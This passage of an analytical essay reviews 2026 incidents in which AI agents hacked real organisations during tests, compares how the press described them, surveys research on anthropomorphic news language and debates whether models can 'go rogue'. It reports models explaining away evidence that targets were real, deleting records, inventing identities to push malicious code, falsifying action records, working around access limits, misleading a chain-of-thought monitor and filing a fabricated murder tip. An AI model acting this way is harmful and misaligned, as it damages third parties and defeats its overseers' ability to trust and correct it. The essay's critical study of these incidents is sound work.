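In July Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It said they differed from OpenAI's case in that the Claude models had used an open path and its newest model had stopped on its own. Anthropic also counted it in its favour that it had found the incidents in a proactive review, while the affected organisations had noticed nothing. But it began the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it had itself missed incidents going back to April.

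On 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July judgement and reported two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour with aims the developer or user did not intend. The first was biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete the task. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A diagram shows that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

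Anthropic changed its view after reading the models' chains of thought more closely and running experiments. In one set of experiments, it re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The research model, which had stopped in the original run, kept attacking in most re-runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

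Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The same criticism applies to much of the reporting on these incidents, which often treats a line from a model's chain of thought as a confession or an alibi.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterward, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers. That is a reason not to take its explanations at face value, though it isn't the same as hiding evidence during an attack. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads chains of thought, and the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

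The September assessment is also a better guide to the models' tendencies than the six runs Anthropic had found among 141,006. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models roughly 30 percent. Anthropic was unsure how far these rates apply to the real world, since the models acted only after correctly writing that the exercise was simulated.

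Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. It released the Mythos 5 transcript and commissioned METR to investigate independently. But in a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar listed the prompts and the models' reasoning among the matters Anthropic had not fully explained to him.

### How the press described the Anthropic cases

The first headlines were generally calmer than those about OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the actor, the harm and the test. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) conveyed that the tests were not properly sealed, and the story distinguished this from the OpenAI incident, in which the models had defeated a barrier. PBS wrote that Anthropic's "models" had hacked three organisations but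 that OpenAI's "rogue models" had hacked one. This wording matched the contrast that Anthropic had drawn in its own favour, and PBS had little other information at the time.

Other outlets merged the two cases. The title of Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* applies "escaped" to both companies' models, although the Claude models had used access that was left open. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second laboratory that month whose technology had "staged real-world autonomous hacks". "Staged" suggests planning, and can also mean "faked".

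The OECD's AI-generated database entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributed the intrusions to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. This was close to Anthropic's July position, which the company abandoned eight days after the entry's date.

After Anthropic revised its explanation, outlets could err by overstating or understating the models' responsibility. TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue and hacked three organizations", then explained that their prompts had wrongly told them they were offline. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* drew on the September assessment but still concluded, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." This was the July explanation, and Anthropic had just explained at length why it no longer accepted it, at least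 for Mythos 5. It also didn't fit Opus 4.7, which had known that its target was real.

An accurate summary has to include both failures. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended, and that the models should have behaved better once they were online.

### Irregular, Meta and Google

Irregular was also involved in the cases at Meta, whose Muse Spark model hacked one company, and Google, whose Gemini model hacked three. In Meta's case, as in Anthropic's, the model had internet access by mistake.

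Different companies trained these models, so a shared weakness in the tests more likely explains how so many of them got online. It can't explain what they did afterwards, because Anthropic's research model and Opus 4.7 were both in exercises built by Irregular, and only the research model stopped. It is much less clear what the Meta and Google models' reasoning contained and whether those models recognised a limit.

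Irregular and Anthropic share responsibility for this incident, which is hard to convey in a headline. Irregular chose the fictional company name that matched a real one. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the connections before the tests or watched the logs during them, and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

### A test with the internet left on deliberately

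The UK's AISI stated pre-emptively in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, that this was "not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to stay away from real people's systems or to avoid deceiving anyone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, and most belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so dividing 19 by 122 would give a misleading rate. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This only partly explains the actions, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

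This case has the strongest evidence of deception. The agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It is less clear whether the agent knew the people were real, and AISI described the evidence as mixed.

The Scientific American headline *AI agents went rogue again* continues "this time with a heap of deception". The part about deception is fair, but "again" groups a test in which agents were deliberately given internet access with one in which agents had broken through a barrier. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, used the institute's own careful adjective, "unsanctioned", but the line directly below the headline said that the models "went rogue".

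### Forms, fees and a false murder tip

The 2026 cases described so far all involved either hacking exercises or an instruction to escape. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions in much more ordinary work. It sorts them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour far less severe than in the hacking incidents.

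These milder cases may be more useful for judging everyday use, though. In September, Anthropic thought the misbehaviour in its hacking incidents was unlikely to occur when nobody was telling Claude to attack. A month later, it reported smaller workarounds in tasks such as web searches and data collection. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports Anthropic's view that prompts with clear targets, permissions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. The company added that it could not rely on better prompts alone because people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

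In the best-known case, on 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page, on a police website, was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

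The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them.

Anthropic said that most of the October behaviours were examples of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press story, repeated the term in its account of the murder tip. The term fits the tip badly, because the model had no restriction on filling in forms, and doing so was a natural way to complete its assignment. The model's error was inventing a witness statement. Somebody had also given it access to live websites with a list of prohibitions that left out an obvious one, filling in forms.

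CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported only what had happened. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) added in its full Futurism headline that the model was "Posing as a Person". The phrase is a reasonable description of the message, which is written in the voice of an eyewitness, but it doesn't establish that the model was trying to mislead the police.

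TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* shifted the blame from Anthropic to its model. The headline continues, "the cops say the rogue behavior is 'unacceptable'", but the police had used that word for Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

### The cases side by side

In this coverage, "escape" has referred to at least three situations. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier without being asked, the Claude models in the Irregular exercises met no barrier, and Mythos Preview got out because a simulated user had told it to. The table names the organisation that set up each test in brackets.

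| Case | Instruction | Barrier | Limit recognised? | Concealment? | Press wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 blackmail test, 2025 (Anthropic) | Act as a company's assistant | None; staged scenario | Unclear | Not at issue | "blackmail threats" (Gulf News) |
| o3 shutdown test, 2025 (Palisade Research) | Solve maths problems and allow shutdown | None to the outside; staged scenario | Unclear | Not at issue | "AI revolt" (The Independent) |
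| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Leave the sandbox and message a researcher | **Defeated on instruction** | Unclear | No; it posted its method publicly | "escapes" (Tech Newsday) |
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | Attack one piece of software | **Defeated without instruction** | Yes, by some agents | Some, mostly from automatic scoring | "escaped containment" (Reuters) |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI (Anthropic, Irregular) | Capture the flag, with "no internet" | **Missing** | Raised, then explained away | None found | "escaped" (Straight Arrow News) |
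| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, Irregular) | Same | **Missing** | Knew the target was real, assumed it was allowed | None found | "escaped" (Straight Arrow News) |
| Internal research model (Anthropic, Irregular) | Same | **Missing** | Yes, late, and it stopped | None found | "escaped" (Straight Arrow News) |
| Early Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, Irregular) | Same | **Missing** | Unclear; it had tried to abort | None found | "went rogue" does not appear in the headline of The Next Web |
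| Live-internet test (AISI) | Solve a hacking challenge | Internet open on purpose | Mixed evidence | Yes, fake identities and edited activity | "went rogue" (Scientific American) |
| Muse Spark (Meta, Irregular) | Hacking test | **Missing** | Unclear | Unclear | Hacking |
| Gemini (Google, Irregular) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Hacking |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | Invent and perform tasks on webpages | No rule against forms | No sign of it | Wrote as if an eyewitness | "rogue behavior" (TechRadar) |
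| Other October cases (Anthropic) | Ordinary tasks such as data collection | Access limits, which the model worked around | Unclear | Unclear | "acting in unintended ways" (Fortune) |

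## How often news writing treats AI as a thinking agent

The headlines quoted so far all concern dramatic incidents, so they cannot show how news writing normally describes AI. Davis warned in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, that journalists can exaggerate the threat AI poses when they attribute intentions and emotions to it. Several research teams have tried to measure how often journalists do this.

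### Counting verbs

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, working with Matthew Baker and Jordan Smith, found that news writing pairs "AI" and "ChatGPT" with mental verbs less often than earlier research and opinion pieces had led them to expect. Mental verbs describe thinking, such as "learns", "means", "needs", "knows" and "understands". The team searched for these pairings in News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. "It's the exact opposite of what I was expecting," Aune said in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026).

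Many of the pairings the researchers found did not humanise AI in context. "AI needs electricity" is no more anthropomorphic than "a car needs petrol", and "AI means" often just introduces a consequence. "AI learns" is harder to classify, because a specialist may read it as a statement about statistics and a lay reader as a comparison with a pupil. Mackiewicz concluded that anthropomorphism "exists on a spectrum" and that strict lists of forbidden words are a mistake.

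A wider search suggests that news writing rarely treats AI as a thinking agent. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 49,120 sentences about AI from 5,846 articles published on 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used a program to label the role of each phrase in its sentence, then counted the sentences in which AI was the one thinking or speaking. The share of these sentences fell from 3.22 percent before the launch to 2.33 percent after it. But their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because coverage of AI grew so quickly, so an ordinary news reader probably saw more of them.

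People reading closely find more anthropomorphic language than a program does. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators sorted 756 claims from 49 articles by the BBC, The New York Times and The Register, a technology site. They marked 7.3 percent as explicitly anthropomorphic ("the model understands") and another 17.2 percent as ambiguous ("the model learnt").

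The sentence-level figures are a better guide than the same study's more alarming finding that 88 percent of the news articles contained some anthropomorphic language. The articles averaged about 15 claims each, so if a quarter of claims are anthropomorphic, chance alone would put at least one in nearly every article. The sentence-level figures support Mackiewicz's view that most news sentences about AI are not anthropomorphic and that many of the rest are borderline.

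### How AnthroScore works

A search based on a list of verbs misses any verb its compilers left out. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University developed AnthroScore, which doesn't use such a list. It estimates whether a sentence would more naturally be about a person or a thing. The calculation has four steps, shown here with part of a sentence from a research abstract: "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it".

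1. Replace the name of the technology, here "the system", with a blank.
2. Use RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to estimate how likely each pronoun is in the blank. Add up the probabilities for human pronouns such as "he" and "she", and separately for non-human ones such as "it".
3. Divide the human total by the non-human total and take the natural logarithm. If the totals were 30 percent and 10 percent, the ratio would be 3 and the score about 1.1.
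4. Average the scores of all the sentences in the text or collection.

The score of one sentence is A = ln(P_human / P_non-human). Zero means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a negative score means the sentence treats the technology as a thing. The percentages in step 3 are invented, but Cheng and colleagues list this sentence among those scoring above 1. "She must decide" is more natural than "it must decide", which raises the score.

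Cheng and colleagues compared 601,964 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers with 13,719 news headlines and opening lines that cited such papers. The headlines scored higher overall, in each of the ten largest research fields, and when compared with the specific papers they cited. Scores rose over the years in the papers, but the headlines showed no statistically significant increase.

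Journalists therefore seem to add humanlike wording, but some of it comes from their sources. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a modified AnthroScore to abstracts that mention large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It reports that the share of abstracts with at least one sentence leaning towards humanlike wording rose from just over 40 percent in January 2023 to 48 percent in December 2024.

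A higher score can still be low, however. In a random sample that Cheng and colleagues drew to check their method, the average score was −3.28, which means non-human pronouns were typically about 27 times as likely as human ones. The comparison with headlines also uses only about 3,000 news mentions of general words such as "system" and "model", compared with about 950,000 in the abstracts.

AnthroScore measures how a sentence is built, so it can miss the sentence's meaning. For example, it gave a high score to a sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think". Shardlow and colleagues found that AnthroScore's results correlated only weakly (0.19) with their annotators' judgements of research abstracts. They acknowledged that it had not been tuned to their categories, and the test did not include news. When Cheng and colleagues checked their own measure, sentences that two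 of them had marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. AnthroScore is probably good enough for comparing large collections of text, but not for judging a single article.

### Morals and frames

Two 2026 studies examine whole stories instead of single sentences. Piper and Pearman used two language models to write the moral of each article from 12 newspapers and news sites and reduce it to keywords. "Skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" were more typical of North American stories, while "progress" and "cooperation" were more typical of stories from China, India and the Middle East.

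They also analysed 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America, about 33 percent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of the others. This counts against the idea that North American journalists are especially hostile to AI. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the published prompts asked how each story represented AI, which is an odd way to measure the tone of an article mainly about something else.

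A cautionary moral is also a poor guide to whether a story treats AI as an agent. Piper and Pearman put "risk" and "safety" in the same category as "accountability" and "responsibility". Both the AP's story about models that broke free and Klonick's essay blaming OpenAI would probably count as cautionary, although the AP and Klonick disagree about who was at fault.

Anthis and colleagues used software to group words that appear in similar contexts across 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter users up to April 2023. One group, which they labelled "Humanlikeness", included "lifelike", "avatar" and "boyfriend", and another, on existential risk, included "take over" and "wipe out". They used early versions of these groups to guide their interviews with AI professionals.

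Interviewees disagreed about whether AI is a tool or a mind. One called the idea of an AI coworker "more a marketing ploy", while another thought a chatbot might qualify as "an early proto-entity". When asked who was responsible for AI's harms, they most often blamed the data. One recalled an ethics committee at a large international organisation that had broken up in a stalemate, partly because members could not agree whether a machine could be a moral agent. The study shows which frames were available before the 2026 incidents, but it does not measure what share of news articles used each one.

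### What the averages miss

All these news collections end by 2024 except News on the Web, which its owners still update. Even an up-to-date average could hide a higher rate in stories about incidents. Suppose these stories supply 1 percent of all sentences about AI, and half of their sentences describe AI as thinking or intending. If the rate elsewhere were 2.33 percent, the overall average would rise only to about 2.8 percent.

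Ryazanov and colleagues found that before ChatGPT's launch, more than a fifth of the sentences in their data that described AI as thinking or speaking came from one type of story, in which an image generator showed what "AI thinks" a celebrity would look like in old age. In the following six months, these stories made up between 5 and 9 percent of a sample of such sentences. A short-lived type of story can therefore shift the average, and coverage of incidents could do the same.

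Counts of mental verbs can also miss incident headlines that present AI as an agent. In the eight headlines about the Hugging Face intrusion compared earlier, the models "hacked", "broke free" and "went rogue", but no headline gave them a mental verb, so a search for "AI knows" or "AI understands" would have found nothing. The filter that Ryazanov and colleagues used would have missed these headlines too, because it accepted "AI" or "the AI" but not longer phrases such as "OpenAI's models".

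The metaphor "broke free" suggests a captive that wanted to get out, without stating that the system wanted anything. A boat can also break free of its moorings, but the rest of the AP headline, "from human control", makes the captive much easier to picture. Adjectives and nouns can also suggest a thinking agent. Fortune's "rogue AI attack" conveys intent through an adjective, and Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* lists nouns such as "reasoning" among the terms that humanise AI.

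### A study of the incident coverage

Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of the 2026 incident coverage by early December. The existing studies suggest how to do one.

The sample could run from 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, to the end of October. It could start with the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues used and add news agencies and the large subscription newspapers that they left out. Researchers should search for the names of the companies and incidents, because a search for "rogue" or "escape" would return only articles that use those words. It would be better to keep every headline and count each shared article text once, because outlets ran the same agency copy under different headlines. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, which made sense for their purpose but would discard important evidence here.

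Studies should report results for headlines separately. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), a study of headlines written by language models, notes that framing is often most concentrated in headlines and that people often read them without the article. Coders could answer the same questions about each headline, each opening sentence and each later sentence that describes the incident.

| Question | Possible answers |
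|---|---|
| Who acts? | AI system; company or staff; nobody named |
| How is the action described? | Mental verb ("decided"); human-type action ("cheated"); metaphor ("broke free"); neutral ("sent a request") |
| How strong is the suggestion of intent? | None; ambiguous; explicit |
| Who makes the claim? | The reporter; a named source who used those words; a named source who did not; the sentence denies it |
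| Does the incident record support it? | Yes; no; the record does not settle it |
| Does the text mention the test and the reduced safeguards? | Both; one; neither |

The first question draws on *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of writing about AI in higher education. The study distinguishes sentences that make the system the actor ("the AI generates feedback") from those that remove the actor ("feedback is generated"). It also covers nouns such as "governance" that can hide who is governing. In incident stories, "the breach" can similarly hide who acted. The second question extends a test from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which checks separately whether AI is the agent and whether the verb is strongly associated with people. "AI is crafting content" meets both conditions, while "AI is being used to produce content" meets neither.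 The answers about sources would show where "OpenAI says" introduces words that OpenAI did not use.

The main comparison group should be other AI stories from the same outlets and weeks. A second group of stories, about break-ins by human hackers, would show which words reporters use for any intrusion. They may use "hacked" for both humans and AI, but "broke free" only for AI. Coding the company statements in the same way would show whether reporters added the words that imply intent or repeated them from the companies.

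A study with about 330 headlines in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 35 percent in the share suggesting intent. The 25 percent is a guess based on Shardlow and colleagues' sentences. Including news agency stories would require a larger sample, because versions of the same AP headline are not independent choices.

Getting coders to agree would be the hardest part. Ryazanov and colleagues used two coders, one trained in computer science and one in social science. They gave the same answer for only 65 percent of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 59.5 percent of those from after it. The computer scientist tended to see established technical terms where the social scientist saw stronger anthropomorphism. Cheng and colleagues reached much better agreement on a simpler yes-or-no question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 after two rounds.

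Cohen's kappa measures how much coders agree beyond chance, which matters when one answer is rare. If two coders each mark 10 percent of sentences as anthropomorphic, they would agree on 82 percent of sentences by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

At least two people from different backgrounds should therefore code every headline independently, after practising on stories outside the sample. The researchers should calculate kappa for each question before the coders discuss their disagreements, and report it. Language models could not simply replace the coders, since the three that Shardlow and colleagues tried were unsuitable for detecting anthropomorphism, even when given ten examples. If the coders still disagree about metaphors, the researchers should publish each coder's results separately, because readers may disagree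 about "broke free" in the same way.

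## Whether a model can be said to "go rogue"

Some critics of the phrase "went rogue" think it is false, because a model has no will of its own. Others think it does harm whether or not it is false, because it gives readers the wrong idea of what happened and makes the company look like a bystander. Together, their case has four premises:

1. Going rogue requires a will.
2. AI models do not have one.
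3. The phrase misleads readers.
4. It moves blame from the company to the machine.

If going rogue requires a will and models have none, then no model has ever gone rogue. But even if models did have wills, the phrase could still mislead readers or protect companies, so answering that objection isn't enough to justify using it.

### Who holds which premise

Few of the critics defend the whole argument. *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), comes closest to arguing that the phrase is false. Newport called malicious intent "a nonsensical notion" for a language model and concluded that no agent had gone rogue. He considered OpenAI's sloppiness the real issue.

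In January, six months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had already gone further, arguing that generative AI cannot intend anything. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) also argued that describing AI in human terms misleads the public and draws attention away from developers.

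In an essay published by VUB, a university in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms wrote that the agents had worked within "an inadequate scoring and action-detection system" and had not developed malicious intentions. Dooms's main complaint is that anthropomorphism shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns the company admiration.

Anika Collier Navaroli also worries mostly about blame. In the Columbia Journalism Review column, Navaroli repeats an argument from 2024 that companies avoid accountability for design flaws when they make their products sound human.

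In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects mainly to what OpenAI did, although his title sounds like a claim about the nature of AI. He writes that OpenAI turned off the safety mechanisms, set tasks that had no answer, and left a way out through Artifactory. He overstates the first point. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and reduced the models' refusals, but it had not removed every restraint, and some agents still declined to take part.

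In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Inie advise writers to describe what people build or use a system to do, and to assign agency to those people.

### The AP's advice, and the AP's headlines

The Associated Press Stylebook, a usage guide that many newsrooms follow, entered the debate on 23 September. According to *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026), its X account posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. Navaroli relays the Stylebook's more practical advice, which is to cover a system's function and performance, its makers and the people it might affect.

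Meir had already announced in 2023, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, that journalists should avoid attributing human characteristics to AI. The AP Stylebook's *AI* guide explains that these systems have no thoughts or feelings but can give the impression that they do. The AP had been giving this advice for about three years when "going rogue" appeared in the headline of its 22 July story, published in the New York newspaper Newsday. The headline did present the rogue models as OpenAI's excuse, and the story quoted a social scientist, Hannes Cools, who rejected the framing. But OpenAI hadn't used the word "rogue", and another AP story, which Newport quotes, joked that the director of *The Terminator* "did warn us".

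The AP does accept that software can act without step-by-step direction. In May it added an entry on the "AI agent", which describes systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). An AP reporter may therefore write that an agent acts autonomously but not that it wants anything. Whether this distinction is sensible depends on what "want" means.

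Landymore collected objections to the September post from three people who work for AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs "*clearly* think and understand", and pointed to their success on a famous mathematical problem. That success is good evidence that a model can reason, but weak evidence about whether it wants anything. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that people routinely use mental words "without literal commitment". The three critics' employers benefit when the public believes AI is capable, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

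### Whether "rogue" requires a will

"Rogue" can describe things without a will, such as an unexpectedly large wave. "Going rogue" is narrower and usually describes a spy, police officer or trader who begins to ignore orders. Colleagues can establish that without knowing what the person felt. On this reading, the phrase requires something that can carry out a task, register the task's limits and act outside them, but it doesn't require resentment or a wish for freedom.

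Navaroli's own example shows that having a will isn't enough to make someone "rogue". A young relative got an iPad onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Navaroli asks whether this "agent" had escaped containment. It obviously had not, though the child certainly had a will and, in Navaroli's words, "a ton of motivation". "Rogue" is the wrong word because the child broke through no barrier and, as far as the story goes, disobeyed nobody. The example fits the Claude models that met an open internet connection much better than it fits OpenAI's agents. Salvaggio's preferred description, "off leash", has a similar problem because a dog off its leash has wants of its own, though the phrase does remind readers that somebody let go of the leash.

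"Rogue" also wrongly suggests an exception, a fault its critics mostly overlook. A rogue officer disobeys while the rest of the force follows orders, but nearly all the agents established on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Salvaggio points out that "1,200 agents" really means one model run 1,200 times. There were actually two models, but nearly all the attacking agents ran on one of them, so attacking was normal behaviour for that model in those conditions. This is worse for OpenAI than a lone defector would be, because it could not solve the problem by removing a few bad agents.

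### Goals without feelings

The claim that models have no will combines two claims. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a research review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of capacity that people attribute to other things. Agency includes planning and self-control, while experience includes pain, pleasure and consciousness. The AP's four verbs mix the two. "Feel" is about experience, "think" is mostly about agency, and "want" could be either. A thirsty person who wants water has an unpleasant feeling, but a chess program "wants" to protect its queen only in the sense that it reliably chooses moves that do so.

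The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of when this second kind of talk is justified. He described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what the thing was built to do, as when somebody expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. A good chess player can often guess a program's next move by assuming that the program is trying to win, although nobody can work out the move from the electrical currents in the computer.

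On this account, a writer may describe a model as having goals when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives, without taking a position on whether it has feelings. Freire and colleagues call such descriptions "as-if" and treat real intentions or consciousness as a separate question. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. A reporter can write that an agent was trying to pass a test without agreeing with Dennett.

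The Hugging Face intrusion is a good test because the agents carried on even though they could already calculate flags that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. That decision makes sense only if they had the goal of passing an impossible task and falsely believed that the program would reject those flags. A simpler description, that they did whatever would raise their scores, leads to the wrong prediction that they would have submitted the flags and stopped.

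This description also explains smaller details. According to METR, agents that had seen the calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at it. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. But METR noted that this agent's transcript ended soon afterward, so it may just have run out of budget.

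Anthropic's experiments test a proposed motive more strictly than an after-the-fact explanation can, because behaviour is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. In July, Anthropic's explanation was roughly that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. If so, clearer evidence that they were real should have stopped it, but in Anthropic's re-runs such evidence generally did not. The intentional stance therefore doesn't oblige anyone to accept the motive a model gives for itself, because a proposed motive can fail a test. The experiments also show the limits of describing models in terms of intentions. The research model that stopped in the original run kept attacking in most re-runs, which is hard to reconcile with a settled intention either to attack or to stop.

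Newport rejects the idea of malicious intent because language models have a "static architecture", presumably meaning that a model's weights don't change while it works. But an agent's record of its work grows as it goes, and the notes on the message board changed what other agents did. The weights do change in training, where OpenAI had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. None of this shows malice, and Newport is probably right that there was none, but that doesn't mean the agents had no goals.

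Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that a language model cannot understand or intend anything because it only calculates which word is likely to come next. This may be a good reason to doubt that a model is aware of anything, but not to avoid describing its behavior in terms of goals. A chess program also only calculates, and "it is attacking the queen" is still the most useful description of what it is doing.

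### Reading intent from what agents wrote

The best evidence that some agents knowingly did something wrong is their chain of thought. One called its attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued, and METR concluded that agents had realised the attack was out of scope and unethical.

The public has seen very little of the agents' reasoning. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim excerpts in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one. METR paraphrased others, and in places it was unsure what an agent had meant. OpenAI's own report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees', as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Readers can therefore study why an agent continued the attack, but not why on-call staff let the test continue.

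A model's account of itself may also be wrong. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give the example of Grok, a chatbot that the social network X had briefly suspended. When users asked Grok why, it gave inconsistent explanations, and X's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that it "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Reasoning that an agent writes while it works is better evidence than a later explanation because it comes before the action and may help shape it, though it can still leave out what mattered most.

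One of METR's findings makes the agents' written reasoning somewhat more credible. Many of the agents aimed to falsify the record of their actions, but there was little sign that they aimed to change their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggested that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. The agents were therefore probably not writing for an audience. Their reasoning is good evidence that they had registered a limit, but weaker evidence of why they ignored it.

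People had also told these agents to attack something. Cools told the AP in July that the system had "followed specific instructions based on the prompt", and Newport argued that such systems were designed to get round internet restrictions and hack servers. METR's August report weakened both arguments, because the prompts had limited each agent to one vulnerability and so had not authorized other attacks. Newport notes that ExploitGym's creators had often seen agents use a different vulnerability from the one provided. That made it easier to foresee that the agents would ignore their instructions, but it did not mean they were allowed to.

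The instructions do matter for the question of hostility. An agent ordered to hack can do so without being hostile, so the attack alone is poor evidence of hostility.

### Misled readers and misplaced blame

Some outlets went further than the evidence. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* described a model that "went rogue and hacked the firm Hugging Face on its own". "On its own" is true in that nobody directed each step, but it could easily suggest that the model had not been given a hacking test.

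Shevlin would reply that readers know how to take such phrases. Shevlin noted that the AP's film critics write that the robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves. But a filmgoer knows that Optimus Prime is fictional, while a newspaper reader has little way of telling how literally a reporter means "went rogue". Software companies themselves disagree about how much of a mind their products have.

Replacing "go rogue" with a more neutral verb may do little to stop readers from attributing motives to a model. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Readers may likewise see motives in even a carefully worded account of a hack. Only experiments with readers can show how much difference the wording makes.

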